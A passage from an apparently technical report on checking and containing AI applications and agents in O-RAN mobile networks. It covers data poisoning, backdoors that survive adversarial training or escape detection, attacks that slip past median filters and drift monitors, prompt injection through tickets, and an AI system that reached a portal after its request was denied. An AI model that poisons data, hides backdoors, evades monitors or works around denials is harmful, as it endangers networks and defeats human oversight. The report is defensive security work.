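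The operator has little reason to sample the energy-saving rApp's predictions, because a computer can check all 84,000 in seconds if it has the right answers. The operator calculates those answers from the sealed copy by applying the approved cleaning rules and averaging the 40 records for each cell-hour, then compares them with the delivered table. In the simplest version of the rApp, this calculation is also the training, so testing every prediction amounts to retraining the model. The altered cell-hour shows 24% in one column and 19.6% in the other. Week-to-week variation doesn't affect the comparison because both columns should come from the same records.

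To catch altered code as well as altered records, the operator should use its own averaging program, or at least read the vendor's code, and should also compare the switch-off decisions.

### The trial on a test bed

A test bed is a small copy of the network with no subscribers on it. The operator installs the rApp there through the SMO, as it would in the live network, and tries to make it fail. The operator can feed the rApp blanks, impossible values and data from the night when the clocks change, or disconnect it while cells are off to see whether they come back on.

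In February 2026 the O-RAN ALLIANCE published test cases for the R1 interface, some of which check that an rApp and the platform correctly exchange requests to train, deploy and discover models. These tests help with part of the acceptance check, but a poisoned model would pass them because it uses the interface in the same way as a clean one.

A test bed with four cells can't show what 500 would do, so the operator should also replay recorded loads in a simulation and work out where the traffic would go. Flagging every hour in which a coverage cell would exceed, say, 80% would catch the earlier case of four capacity cells switched off together. This test finds the overload whether an attacker lowered the records or a programmer misread a blank. It would miss one of those four cells being switched off on its own, because the coverage cell would rise only from 30% to 54%, but that mistake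 does much less harm.

### Why large models are harder to check

Exhaustive testing and retraining are both hard to apply to a large neural network. The xApp that Uddin and colleagues tested is small by current standards, yet it reads 160 numbers at a time. Even if each number could take only ten values, there would be 10^160 possible inputs. The operator can therefore test only a sample, which may miss a backdoor that responds to a tiny share of inputs.

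Repeating a language model's pretraining would cost far more than most operators would spend on checking a tool that sorts trouble tickets. The vendor also usually can't supply the pretraining data, because it got the base model from someone else. Even with the same random seed, retraining can give a slightly different model, because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order from one run to the next and the resulting rounding differences build up.

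For a medium-sized model, the operator can use this variation to check the delivered model. It trains the model five times on the sealed data and notes how much each prediction differs between runs. If its runs for one cell-hour all predict between 23.5% and 24.5% and the delivered model predicts 19.6%, someone should explain the difference. If its runs range from 18% to 28%, the comparison is inconclusive for that cell-hour, though the operator might reasonably question whether to let such an unstable model switch off cells.

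The vendor can also save the model at regular points during training so that the operator can repeat selected stretches. Researchers proposed this in 2021 as "proof of learning". The sampling problem applies here too. If one of 1,000 stretches was tampered with, repeating 50 at random gives a 5% chance of finding it. The operator must also tolerate small differences between runs, and later researchers have exploited that tolerance to forge training records that pass.

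If a vendor has fine-tuned a model, the operator can at least repeat the fine-tuning from the same base model. This shows whether the vendor's fine-tuning was clean, but it doesn't check the base model.

### Cleaning out poison and limiting its effect

When an operator can't verify where every training record came from, it can try to limit the effect of bad records on the model. Data sanitising removes or corrects suspicious records before training. Robust training keeps them but limits how much any of them can affect the model. ETSI's *Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) lists defences of this general kind as mitigations for attacks on training.

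The simplest robust method for the rApp would be to replace the average with the median, the middle value. Eight records of 2% among 32 near 24% leave the median close to 24%, so the attack fails. But the attacker can adapt. Suppose that of the 40 honest loads, 10 are below 20%, 10 are between 20% and 24%, and 20 are at 24% or slightly more. An attacker who lowers the middle 10 and one of the top 20 to 19% puts 21 records below the 20% threshold, which brings the median below it too. This takes 11 changed records instead of eight, but none has to move by more than about five points. A filter that looks for unusual values would catch a load of 2% but would have no basis for rejecting one of 19%.

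Using the median has a drawback even when nobody attacks. The four match nights beside the stadium have as little effect on it as the eight false records, so the cell is switched off during the match.

Research on larger data sets has found the same difficulty. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2022), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang designed poisoned examples to get past common data filters, partly by placing them close together so they no longer looked unusual. Adding poisoned examples equal to 3% of the training data raised a spam detector's error rate from 3% to 24%. Data filters still help against careless attackers and honest mistakes, which may well be the more common problem.

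Some robust methods guarantee that changing a limited number of records won't alter the result. In the 15-model vote described earlier, an attacker can't reverse a unanimous result by changing seven records, but can by changing eight. Such a guarantee is useful only if the operator can compare that limit with the number of records an attacker could plausibly change.

### Looking for backdoors

How an operator can check a model for backdoors depends on whether it has the training data. If it does, it can run every example through the model and examine the internal activity. Poisoned examples often form a separate cluster because the model responds to the trigger rather than the usual features. If the operator has only the model, it can search for the trigger. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, searches for the smallest change that pushes all inputs towards a given answer. If "switch off"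 requires a far smaller change than any other answer, the model may contain a backdoor.

These methods work best on the kinds of triggers they were designed to detect, such as a small patch in a picture. A trigger made of ordinary measurements, like the cell with exactly 19 phones, is harder for them to detect. The filter that Uddin and colleagues tested had the same weakness and recovered little when the attack resembled poor reception.

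In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner that detects backdoors in language models. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so a tester can sometimes get one to reproduce fragments of them and use these to reconstruct the trigger. The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a tool that the vendor only hosts. It also works better on backdoors that produce one fixed output than on those that change behaviour more loosely.

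Trying to remove a backdoor through training can make it harder to detect. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave language models a backdoor and then used adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalises the model for them. The models learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely and stopped misbehaving on inputs that only resembled it, so a tester could easily have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

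Checks for backdoors also have a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how an outside company hired to train a model could plant a backdoor that nobody could find by querying the model, under standard assumptions in cryptography. The trigger works like a digital signature, so finding one by trial and error is as hard as forging the signature. For some simple types of model, even a customer who can inspect the parameters and the training data can't detect the backdoor. There is no sign that real attackers use such methods, but an operator shouldn't accept a backdoor scan as a substitute for control over how the vendor trained the model.

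Ericsson says that security for AI is in an "early, formative phase" and that attacks on models are hard to detect because the models keep changing as they train on new data. The company sells both AI applications and the platform that hosts them, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

### What O-RAN requires and what anyone tests

The O-RAN ALLIANCE lists 14 mandatory items under AI security. They include preventing poisoning, securing the data, adversarial training, differential privacy, explainable models, splitting a model into parts, and combining several models. Many of these are techniques rather than results, and they don't suit every product. For example, a model that is just a table of averages is already explainable, and enough differential privacy to protect single load records would spoil its predictions. Adversarial training could help hide a backdoor, if the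 *Sleeper Agents* result carries over to network models. An operator should ask the vendor which items apply, how it meets them and what evidence it can show.

These requirements are recent. ETSI's June 2025 version of the specification, *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025), has eleven headings for requirements that apply across the whole network, including SBOMs, passwords and logs, but none for AI. Version 13 added requirements for AI security, according to the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *76 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since July 2025*. The O-RAN ALLIANCE reported that version 14, in February 2026, added checks on what a model depends on and required the onboarding service to verify that software is authentic and intact. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's *Inside O-RAN Specification Development Publication Trains* (2026) describes three rounds of publication a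 year. A contract that cites the 2025 ETSI version would leave out the AI requirements, so the operator should name the version it means.

O-RAN's security tests lag behind its security requirements. In 2024, the Open RAN MoU, a group of large European operators, complained that the test specifications covered only about 34% of the requirements and asked for 60% by the end of that year. It said certification makes little sense while most requirements have no test. Coverage has grown since, but mainly outside AI. The O-RAN ALLIANCE says the additions in version 13 of its test specification, from July 2026, concentrate on encryption, certificates and the link between radio units and base station computers. Its summaries of that version and the two before it mention no test for AI. There therefore appears to be no standard test that could disprove a vendor's claim that it prevents data poisoning.

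#### NESAS and security assurance specifications

Certification might fill part of the gap. The GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, created a scheme in which outsiders assess equipment makers. GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (2025), known as NESAS, has two main parts. Auditors examine how the vendor develops and maintains its products, and a laboratory tests the product against a security assurance specification (SCAS), which sets out requirements and test cases for one type of network function. The vendor must also give the laboratory evidence that it followed the audited processes when it built that product, because otherwise it could show auditors its best team and ship another team's work.

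The O-RAN ALLIANCE is preparing specifications that NESAS can use. It planned three for 2026, covering the radio unit, the distributed unit and the SMO. It published the first, for the radio unit, in July, along with a security certificate for such units. None of the three covers an rApp, an xApp or a model. A certified SMO would help an operator, because the SMO verifies signatures and holds the original load records, but its certification would not show whether a vendor's application running on it is secure.

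The process audit comes closest to examining a vendor's training environment, but it wasn't designed to do so. GSMA defines the development process as planning, design, implementation, testing, release, production and delivery, and does not list collecting data, cleaning it or training a model. An auditor who looks at how the vendor controls access to its source code might also ask who can edit the training data, but an operator can't assume they did. The scheme is meant for suppliers of network equipment, so it is also unclear whether a company that sells only rApps would count as an "equipment vendor".

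Neither scheme, as published, sets out a test of the environment in which a vendor trains its models. GSMA intends NESAS as a common baseline to which operators can add their own requirements, and such a test would be the first to add. An operator could ask the auditor to list every account that can write to the training data and to trace one delivered model back to its export. The auditor would learn more by altering a few load records in a test copy, with the agreement of the vendor's management, and seeing whether anyone at the vendor notices. If NESAS later adds requirements for training, its rules already allow an interim audit limited to the new requirements, so vendors wouldn't have to repeat the whole assessment.

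### Trade secrets

Much of this procedure conflicts with the vendor's wish to keep its methods private, since the transformation record shows how the vendor cleans data. If the training set also includes other customers' records, the vendor can't return all of it without breaking its promises to them.

The objection is weaker for the energy-saving rApp, whose data-cleaning rules fit on a page. For a more complex model, the operator has to decide what information it needs and who should have it.

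The contract calls for a provenance summary, which contains hashes of the vendor's code and data but not the files themselves. The operator can't use the summary to detect poisoning in advance, but the vendor can't later change the record of which code and data it used.

A third-party auditor can go further by repeating the training on the vendor's premises with the operator's sealed copy. The auditor reports only whether the delivered model matches, so the vendor doesn't have to share its code with the operator. The drawbacks are the price, the shortage of people who understand both telecoms and machine learning, and the fact that the vendor will probably pay the auditor. Weekly audits are not feasible, so the auditor might repeat the training for a major release and for a few weekly updates chosen without notice.

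*Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* lists several ways to check a model whose workings the buyer can't see: reproducible builds, benchmark data, information about the training, and watermarks. It also finds that earlier surveys largely neglected these methods. A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets a company show that a model is its own, but it gives no assurance about the training data. Attackers may also be able to remove it, a threat that the O-RAN ALLIANCE added to its study of AI security in February 2026. Some watermarks consist of secret inputs that produce a particular answer, as backdoors do, so the vendor should declare any watermark before the operator scans the model for backdoors.

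#### Attested training

Attested training replaces the auditor with a processor that supports confidential computing. The vendor trains the model inside the processor's protected area. The processor hashes the program when it starts, and the program records the hashes of the data it reads and the model it produces. The processor then signs a statement containing these hashes with a key built into the chip. The operator checks that the data hash matches its sealed export and that the model hash matches the delivered file. If both match, the operator knows which data and which program produced the model, without seeing the program.

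The processor's statement doesn't show that the program is correct. If the code has been altered to lower the average for one cell, the processor will still attest that it ran. Someone the operator trusts therefore has to read the code and record its hash, and do so again whenever the code changes. The data must also be cleaned inside the protected area, or its hash won't match the export.

Attested training is more convincing when it runs at a cloud provider that neither company controls, because a vendor running it in its own server room could use its physical access to forge attestations. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere presented TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access and uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read a server's memory traffic. They extracted keys that let them forge attestations for current Intel and AMD processors.

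All this would be excessive for the 84,000 averages. The vendor can disclose its cleaning rules under a confidentiality agreement, and the operator can repeat the calculation before each release. For a neural network trained on several operators' data, attested training and one independent reading of the code are probably the best an operator can ask for at present. A small vendor may be unable to provide either, and the operator then has to decide how much of its network to entrust to a model it could only partly check.

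## Limiting, watching and updating the model in service

An operator that could only partly check a model can still limit which cells the model can affect, when, and by how much. These limits must hold even when the model is wrong in a way nobody foresaw, so they should not depend on anything the vendor supplies.

### Identity and permissions

Under zero trust, an application must prove its identity, and the platform checks each request against a list of what that application may do. Under ETSI's edition of the O-RAN security requirements, every rApp has a unique, random identifier, and the R1 interface must support mutual authentication, in which the rApp and the platform verify each other's certificates. The operator's certificate authority issues each xApp a certificate containing that xApp's identifier, which makes it hard for one xApp to impersonate another.

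The energy-saving rApp needs to read hourly loads and the cell map, and to request that capacity cells on a fixed list be switched on or off. It does not need phone locations or handover records, and it should have no control over coverage cells. The operator should enforce these limits in the SMO, because the rApp's settings come from the vendor.

Riggio estimates that checking each request adds roughly 2 to 10 milliseconds. That delay makes no difference to an rApp that acts once an hour, but an xApp may have only 10 milliseconds for its whole decision. *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* argues that zero trust has to work at the speed of the radio network.

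Operators can limit where an application acts more easily than how it acts. ETSI lets an operator restrict an xApp to certain base stations and functions. The controller receiving policies over A1 must check that they have the right format and valid values and don't arrive too fast. Riggio describes a harmful policy that would pass the format and range checks in an open-source platform while changing a priority level from 8 to 6 and cutting a guaranteed download speed by 25%. An operator could catch such a policy by also limiting how much a value may change in a day.

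Permissions also tend to be too broad from the start. In one of Riggio's hypothetical scenarios, a legitimate energy-efficiency rApp can read handover records for the whole network because staff installed it in a hurry. Six months later, an intruder takes over the rApp and gains that access. Riggio tested three levels of access in an emulated network. An rApp that could read everything reconstructed movement patterns in 4.7 hours on average, and one that could read only loads and handover records took 14.3 hours. An rApp that could read only loads couldn't reconstruct them within a day.

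The last result is true almost by definition, because the "pattern" is a table of handover success rates that a load-only rApp never receives. The table also describes cells, not individual people. The experiment is still a fair reason to withhold handover records from an rApp that doesn't need them. Riggio recommends reviewing permissions at least quarterly.

### Isolation and outbound connections

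Applications on a controller usually run in containers, which share an operating system but should keep their data and processes apart. Kubernetes, the software that commonly manages containers, gives each one a token for access to its control system by default. Riggio warns that if several rApps share an area with no network rules between them, an intruder in one can use this token to find the others and collect their data. The operator can disable the token and block all traffic between applications except what they need. It should list those needs first, or the block may break something that works.

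Connections to the vendor need the same treatment. The platform in Riggio's scenario sends data to the rApp every minute, so a compromised rApp can forward copies without making extra requests, and the platform's logs look normal. An alarm for large transfers wouldn't help much either, because a week of load records for all 500 cells is 84,000 records of 20 bytes each, or about 1.7 megabytes, which is smaller than many phone photos.

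It is safer to block outbound connections by default. If the rApp has to check its licence, it can do so through a gateway that logs the traffic. The operator fetches updates itself and opens remote support sessions only when it has asked for help.

None of this works if the vendor hosts the rApp, because the loads have to leave the network and the commands come from outside. The operator can still send only the necessary fields and check every incoming command before the SMO carries it out.

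### Gaps in the standards

Riggio's study covers four routes of attack: the supply chain, harmful policies, copying of network data, and movement from one rApp to another. It finds that O-RAN specifications don't require a log of each data delivery, define specific isolation controls, or provide for a monitored trial period before an rApp gets full control. It also describes mutual authentication on R1 as recommended but not always mandatory. ETSI's edition requires R1 to support it, but an operator still has to confirm that its platform supplier has turned it on.

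The O-RAN ALLIANCE's list of unfinished zero-trust work includes backups, supply-chain protection, and policies for dividing the network into separate zones and monitoring them.

Alimohammadi, Şahin and colleagues (2026) report in *rApp/xApp Attestation* that O-RAN does not require the platform to check that a running application is still the one the operator installed. They built a prototype of such a check for xApps. The controller sends the xApp a new number for each check, the xApp hashes its program code with that number, and the controller compares the result with a hash of its own trusted copy. Checking a 10-megabyte xApp took less than 40 milliseconds.

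The prototype detected altered and injected code but missed changes outside the executable code. A model's parameters would normally be outside it, so someone could probably change 24 to 19.6 in the table of predictions without the check detecting it. The operator could also hash the model file, provided the file changes only with approved updates.

Applications that aren't malicious can also conflict, for example if one rApp switches off a cell just as another steers phones towards it. In July 2026, the O-RAN ALLIANCE published its first report on conflicts between the services that rApps use. Its work on conflicting A1 policies is still at the study stage.

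### Limits outside the model

A poisoned model makes requests that its permissions allow, but at the wrong time. To stop these requests, the SMO or the base station has to compare each one with network conditions.

#### How many cells, and which

The obvious limit, a minimum number of active cells, would not stop the rApp from switching off many cells in one area. Suppose the 500 cells form 100 groups, each with one coverage cell and four capacity cells, and the operator requires 400 cells to stay on. The rApp could then switch off all 100 capacity cells in 25 neighbouring groups. The earlier attack on 80 cells would also fall within the limit. A single total also suits real networks poorly because cells differ so much in how long they can stay off. *Quantifying the Energy-Saving and QoS Trade-Off in Traffic Offloading* (2026) examined 195 5G cells and found that about a third could stay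 off for an entire week, while some could be off for less than 20% of it.

A limit for each group works better. Before a switch-off, the SMO adds the capacity cell's current load to that of its coverage cell and blocks the switch-off if the total would exceed, say, 80%. In the earlier case of a coverage cell at 30% and four capacity cells at 24% each, the first switch-off brings the coverage cell to 54% and the second to 78%. The SMO blocks the third, which would bring it to 102%. The SMO must take the loads from the base station, because the vendor's predictions may be wrong.

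*Maximising Energy Efficiency in Large-Scale Open RAN* (2025) describes a stricter rule, under which a lightly used cell may sleep only if each of its phones gets a strong enough signal from a neighbouring cell that is less than 50% loaded. The rule accounts for phones that the coverage cell has room for but can't reach.

#### Waking cells up

Traffic may also arrive after a cell has gone to sleep. *Mobile Network Control with a World Model* (2026) describes a base station that wakes a capacity cell when the load on its coverage cell passes a threshold. The base station typically reacts within seconds, whereas an rApp can adjust the threshold at most once every 15 minutes. The operator should cap the threshold, since a bad rApp could otherwise raise it to 100%.

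*ONDT* (2026) tests a similar split of control in a simulated copy of a network. The model switches cells off, and a rule based on measured download speeds switches them back on. This saved about 35% of the energy, but the share of cases with inadequate speed rose by 3 to 4 percentage points, so the wake-up rule didn't prevent all the harm.

A slower correction is to make the rApp more cautious after bad results. In *Large-scale wireless network management via Open-RAN Tandem Apps* (2026), the rApp lowers its switch-off threshold when the average outage is too high and cells keep switching on and off. Such an average could easily hide one overloaded group.

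#### Limits on time

The operator can prevent switch-offs from causing daytime outages by allowing them only at night. In a week of data from 70 cells, *A Practical AI-Driven Strategy for Cell On/Off Switching under Adaptable QoS Constraints* (2026) found that about 70% of switch-off decisions fell between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m. The estimated saving was 133 watt-hours for every quarter-hour off, regardless of the time of day, so a night-only rule would lose roughly 30% of the total saving. Switch-offs could still cause outages at night.

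A minimum time between changes stops a cell from switching on and off in quick succession. *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications* (2026) proves that if changes are at least T time slots apart, a cell can change at most L/T times, rounded up, in L slots, and at most half of those changes, rounded up, are switch-offs. A four-hour minimum therefore allows at most six changes a day, at most three of them switch-offs, whatever the model outputs. Emergency wake-ups must be exempt, or an overloaded area could wait up to four hours for a cell to be switched back on.

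| Limit | One cell with 24% load off | Four cells in one group off at 3 a.m. | Stadium cell off during a match | Cell left on needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 400 active cells | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Coverage cell at 80% or less | Allows | Stops the third and fourth | Stops it if the crowd has arrived | Allows |
| Wake-up rule | Allows | Corrects it after a short overload | Corrects it after a short overload | Allows |
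| Switch-offs only from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. | Allows | Allows | Stops it before 9 p.m. | Allows |
| Four hours between changes | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |

All five limits allow the attack on a single cell, which does little damage. They also allow predictions that are too high, which can leave a cell on needlessly. If that happens for one hour a week, the cell wastes about 28 kilowatt-hours a year.

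### Staged rollout, approval and fallback

In a staged rollout, a new model controls a few cells first. For the energy-saving rApp, each stage has to last at least a week because the model's predictions take effect only once a week.

The choice of cells for the first stage also affects the chance of catching a poisoned model. Suppose the model would overload 20 of the 100 groups by switching off all four capacity cells in each. There is only about a one-in-eight chance that 50 capacity cells picked at random include the three from one affected group needed for an overload. The chance of including an affected group rises to about 90% if the first stage covers ten whole groups, also 50 cells. The vendor shouldn't know which groups come first.

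A person can't approve every decision. If 400 capacity cells sleep for six hours a night, the rApp makes 16,800 hourly decisions a week. Reviewing them at ten seconds each would take about 47 hours, and nobody would do it properly. A more realistic approach is to show an engineer only the hours in which the new model would switch a cell off and the old one would not, next to the operator's own load figures.

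The fallback for this rApp is to leave every capacity cell on and pay for the extra electricity. An older model from the same vendor is a poor fallback, since it may have the same fault. If the rApp crashes while cells are asleep, something else has to wake them. The SMO could make every switch-off expire after an hour unless the rApp renews it. The operator should test this on live cells by disconnecting the rApp on a quiet night and timing how long the cells take to return.

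### Watching for drift and slow poisoning

Monitoring can cover the model's input data, its decisions, and their effects on the network. Input checks find broken counters and changed units, but they miss an edit to the vendor's copy of the data, because the data in the SMO remain correct. Output checks can show, for example, that one district has twice as many switch-offs as last month. Network results such as overloads and dropped calls reveal harm from any cause, but only after it has begun.

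The O-RAN ALLIANCE requires monitoring for abnormal use of computing resources and for signs of login or flooding attacks. A poisoned average takes no more computing power than a clean one, so monitoring resource use would not reveal it.

All models become less accurate as the world changes. Engineers call this drift, and slow poisoning can look just like it. Suppose, as before, that loads for a given cell-hour vary from week to week with a standard deviation of six points. Each weekly update replaces one of the 40 records, which normally moves the prediction by about 0.2 points. The gradual attack described earlier starts from a prediction of 24% and lowers it by 0.55 points a week. By chance alone, the predictions for around 400 of the 84,000 cell-hours fall by at least that much in any week.

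Eight such falls in a row are too many to plausibly be chance, but a summer holiday could have caused them. A more patient attacker could lower each new record by only five points and bring the prediction below 20% in 33 weeks. About 30 cell-hours that the attacker hadn't touched would show an equally large fall by chance.

The operator can tell a real summer lull from tampering by comparing the predictions with its own measurements. In a real lull both fall, but if someone has altered the vendor's copy, only the predictions do. The comparison stops working once the cell is off, which is another reason to leave the cell on in occasional weeks. It also fails if the attacker altered the figures before they reached the SMO.

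Riggio measured how much manipulation a monitor can miss. A malicious rApp in the emulated network skewed its policies by up to 20% of the permitted range, and a detector compared them with an honest rApp's policies. The detector missed a 5% skew every time. It missed a 10% skew when it examined 50 policies but caught one when it examined 200. Riggio estimates that operators without long records can, in practice, detect skews only down to about 12%.

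At one policy a second, 200 policies take just over three minutes. The energy-saving rApp makes one decision per cell per hour, so 200 decisions for one cell take more than eight days, and 200 decisions for the same hour every Tuesday take almost four years. The detector also examined each setting separately, so it could miss small changes to several settings that do harm only in combination.

#### Who sees the alarms

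If the vendor runs the monitoring, its staff see the alarms first. They know the model best and may have seen the same fault at another customer. But they also have a reason to call an alarm false, and an intruder in the vendor's systems could switch the alarms off. The operator should therefore receive every alarm unfiltered and at the same time as the vendor. It should also monitor coverage-cell loads itself, which requires no knowledge of the model.

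In another of Riggio's hypothetical scenarios, a malicious rApp slowly degrades service for business customers. The operator's staff attribute this to seasonal growth and start planning extra capacity, and nobody tells the security team. According to AI News, ETSI's AI standard requires system operators to analyse logs for drift and gradual changes that could indicate a breach, so unexplained drift should be reported to the security team as well as the radio engineers.

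### Retraining as a new delivery

A retrained model can behave differently even if its code hasn't changed, so every earlier check applies again. According to AI News, ETSI's advice to treat a major update as a new version also covers retraining on new data. Under the O-RAN requirements, application updates must meet the same security requirements as the original package. It is less clear whether a weekly file of new averages counts as an application update, but the operator should treat it as one.

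A computer can repeat most checks on the energy-saving rApp in minutes. It can verify the signature, compare hashes, recalculate the averages and simulate the loads. *Towards a Zero-Trust Supply-Chain Assurance Rubric for O-RAN RIC Applications* (Chiu, 2026) makes updating a separate stage with its own gate. The operator checks the signature and the build record, compares the permissions the new version requests with those already approved, and rolls that version out in steps. Chiu worked through the framework on paper and has not tested it in a network.

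Frequent updates help a model keep up with changes such as a new housing estate or a closed road. They also let a poisoned record reach the network within days, and staff who approve updates every week soon stop reading them. A quarterly schedule leaves time for a proper trial, but the model can be up to 13 weeks out of date. This hardly matters for the table of averages, because in steady conditions a typical prediction moves by about 0.8 points in 13 weeks, so only cell-hours very close to 20% would change. A model that reacts to the past few days of traffic would lose much more accuracy.

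Some models learn continuously in service, so the operator has no delivered update to check before the model changes. The operator can let the model train as often as the vendor likes but allow only a frozen copy to control cells. Before a new copy takes over, it runs alongside the old one for a week without controlling any cells, and engineers examine where their outputs differ.

ETSI recommends protecting applications against downgrades, because an attacker could reinstall a version with a known flaw. But a complete ban would also stop the operator from rolling back a bad update. Chiu's list of evidence includes a recorded authorisation for each rollback. Delivering the code and the model separately also helps, because the operator can then return to last month's model and keep this month's security patches.

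### Responding to a suspected poisoning

The operator should first protect the network by waking the capacity cells and stopping the SMO from accepting the rApp's requests, even if the cause may turn out to be a bug. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose a series of responses: isolate the application but keep observing it, reduce its permissions, quarantine it for inspection, deactivate it, and finally reinstate it after validation. The operator should immediately isolate an application that may have overloaded cells, suspend its data feed, and replace any keys the vendor holds.

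Liang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* that an open network lets operators isolate and patch single components without overhauling the whole system.

Another reason to isolate the rApp before deactivating it is that stopping a container can erase its memory and temporary files. Before stopping the container, the operator should copy these, along with the model file, the rApp's requests and the SMO's logs, and hash every copy. The vendor has to freeze its training data, code and access logs at the same time. Legal reporting deadlines may already be running during this work.

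#### Finding the last trusted version

Suppose the operator notices a problem in week 38, and the earliest intruder login in the vendor's logs is from week 30. If the vendor keeps its logs for only ten weeks, they begin in week 28, so the intruder could have logged in before then and even the model from week 29 may not be safe. If the model is a table of averages, the operator can check by recalculating old versions from its sealed exports until it finds one that matches. With a large neural network, it may have to rely on the logs and choose a version from well before the first suspicious login.

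Restoring the old model isn't enough, because an altered record stays in the 40-week window and would cause the same fault at the next retraining. The operator therefore retrains from its own data, but these may also reflect the attack. If the rApp wrongly kept a cell off for eight Tuesdays, the operator's genuine records contain eight zeros. The average falls to 19.2%, as in the earlier case of blanks filled with zeros, so a clean model trained on these records would switch the cell off again. The operator has to mark those hours as missing. Riggio describes the same problem in a controller whose own models learn from the period of bad service, so the harm continues after the malicious policy ends.

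#### What else came from the same place

An intruder who could edit one training set could probably reach others. The operator should list every model, update and data set that passed through the same accounts or computers, including products from the same vendor that seem to work well. It should also assume that the intruder copied whatever data the vendor held. The operator then puts the repaired rApp back into service in stages, as it would a new one.

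### When the component is an AI agent

An AI agent uses a language model to choose its steps. It might read a trouble ticket, query a database and change a network setting. The energy-saving rApp can only ask to switch listed cells on or off, so the operator can write down everything it might do wrong, but an agent with access to several systems can combine permissions in ways that nobody anticipated. A ticket could also contain text that the agent mistakes for an instruction.

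Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, mentions an AI system that accessed an Australian government portal after its first request was denied. Pearce asks how much autonomy operators can safely give an agent if they can't prove what it did or whether it stayed within its limits.

Researchers mostly recommend letting an AI agent propose changes but not carry them out. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026) argues that an agent's proposals should be in a form that other software can check, and that the agent should have no authority to implement them. The system should also fail safely when data are missing or the operator's intention is unclear. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) adds narrowly defined tools and explicit budgets as safeguards. *LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation*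 (2026) applies the separation between proposing and acting to an rApp. The language model can request more evidence and recommend a change, but the orchestration layer makes the change only after a person approves it.

An engineer's approval is weaker protection if the engineer sees only the agent's own explanation, because a backdoored agent could propose a harmful change and give a plausible reason for it. The approval screen should show the exact change, along with measurements taken directly from the network. The agent also needs its own account, because anything it does under an engineer's login will be logged as the engineer's action. It must not be able to edit its own limits or logs.

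If a bad rApp switches off cells, the operator can switch them back on. But an agent may have changed settings in several systems, closed tickets and sent data to a supplier, and some of those actions can't be undone. Investigators need a record that links each request to the data the agent read, the tools it used and the results. Without one, they have to search every system the agent could reach.
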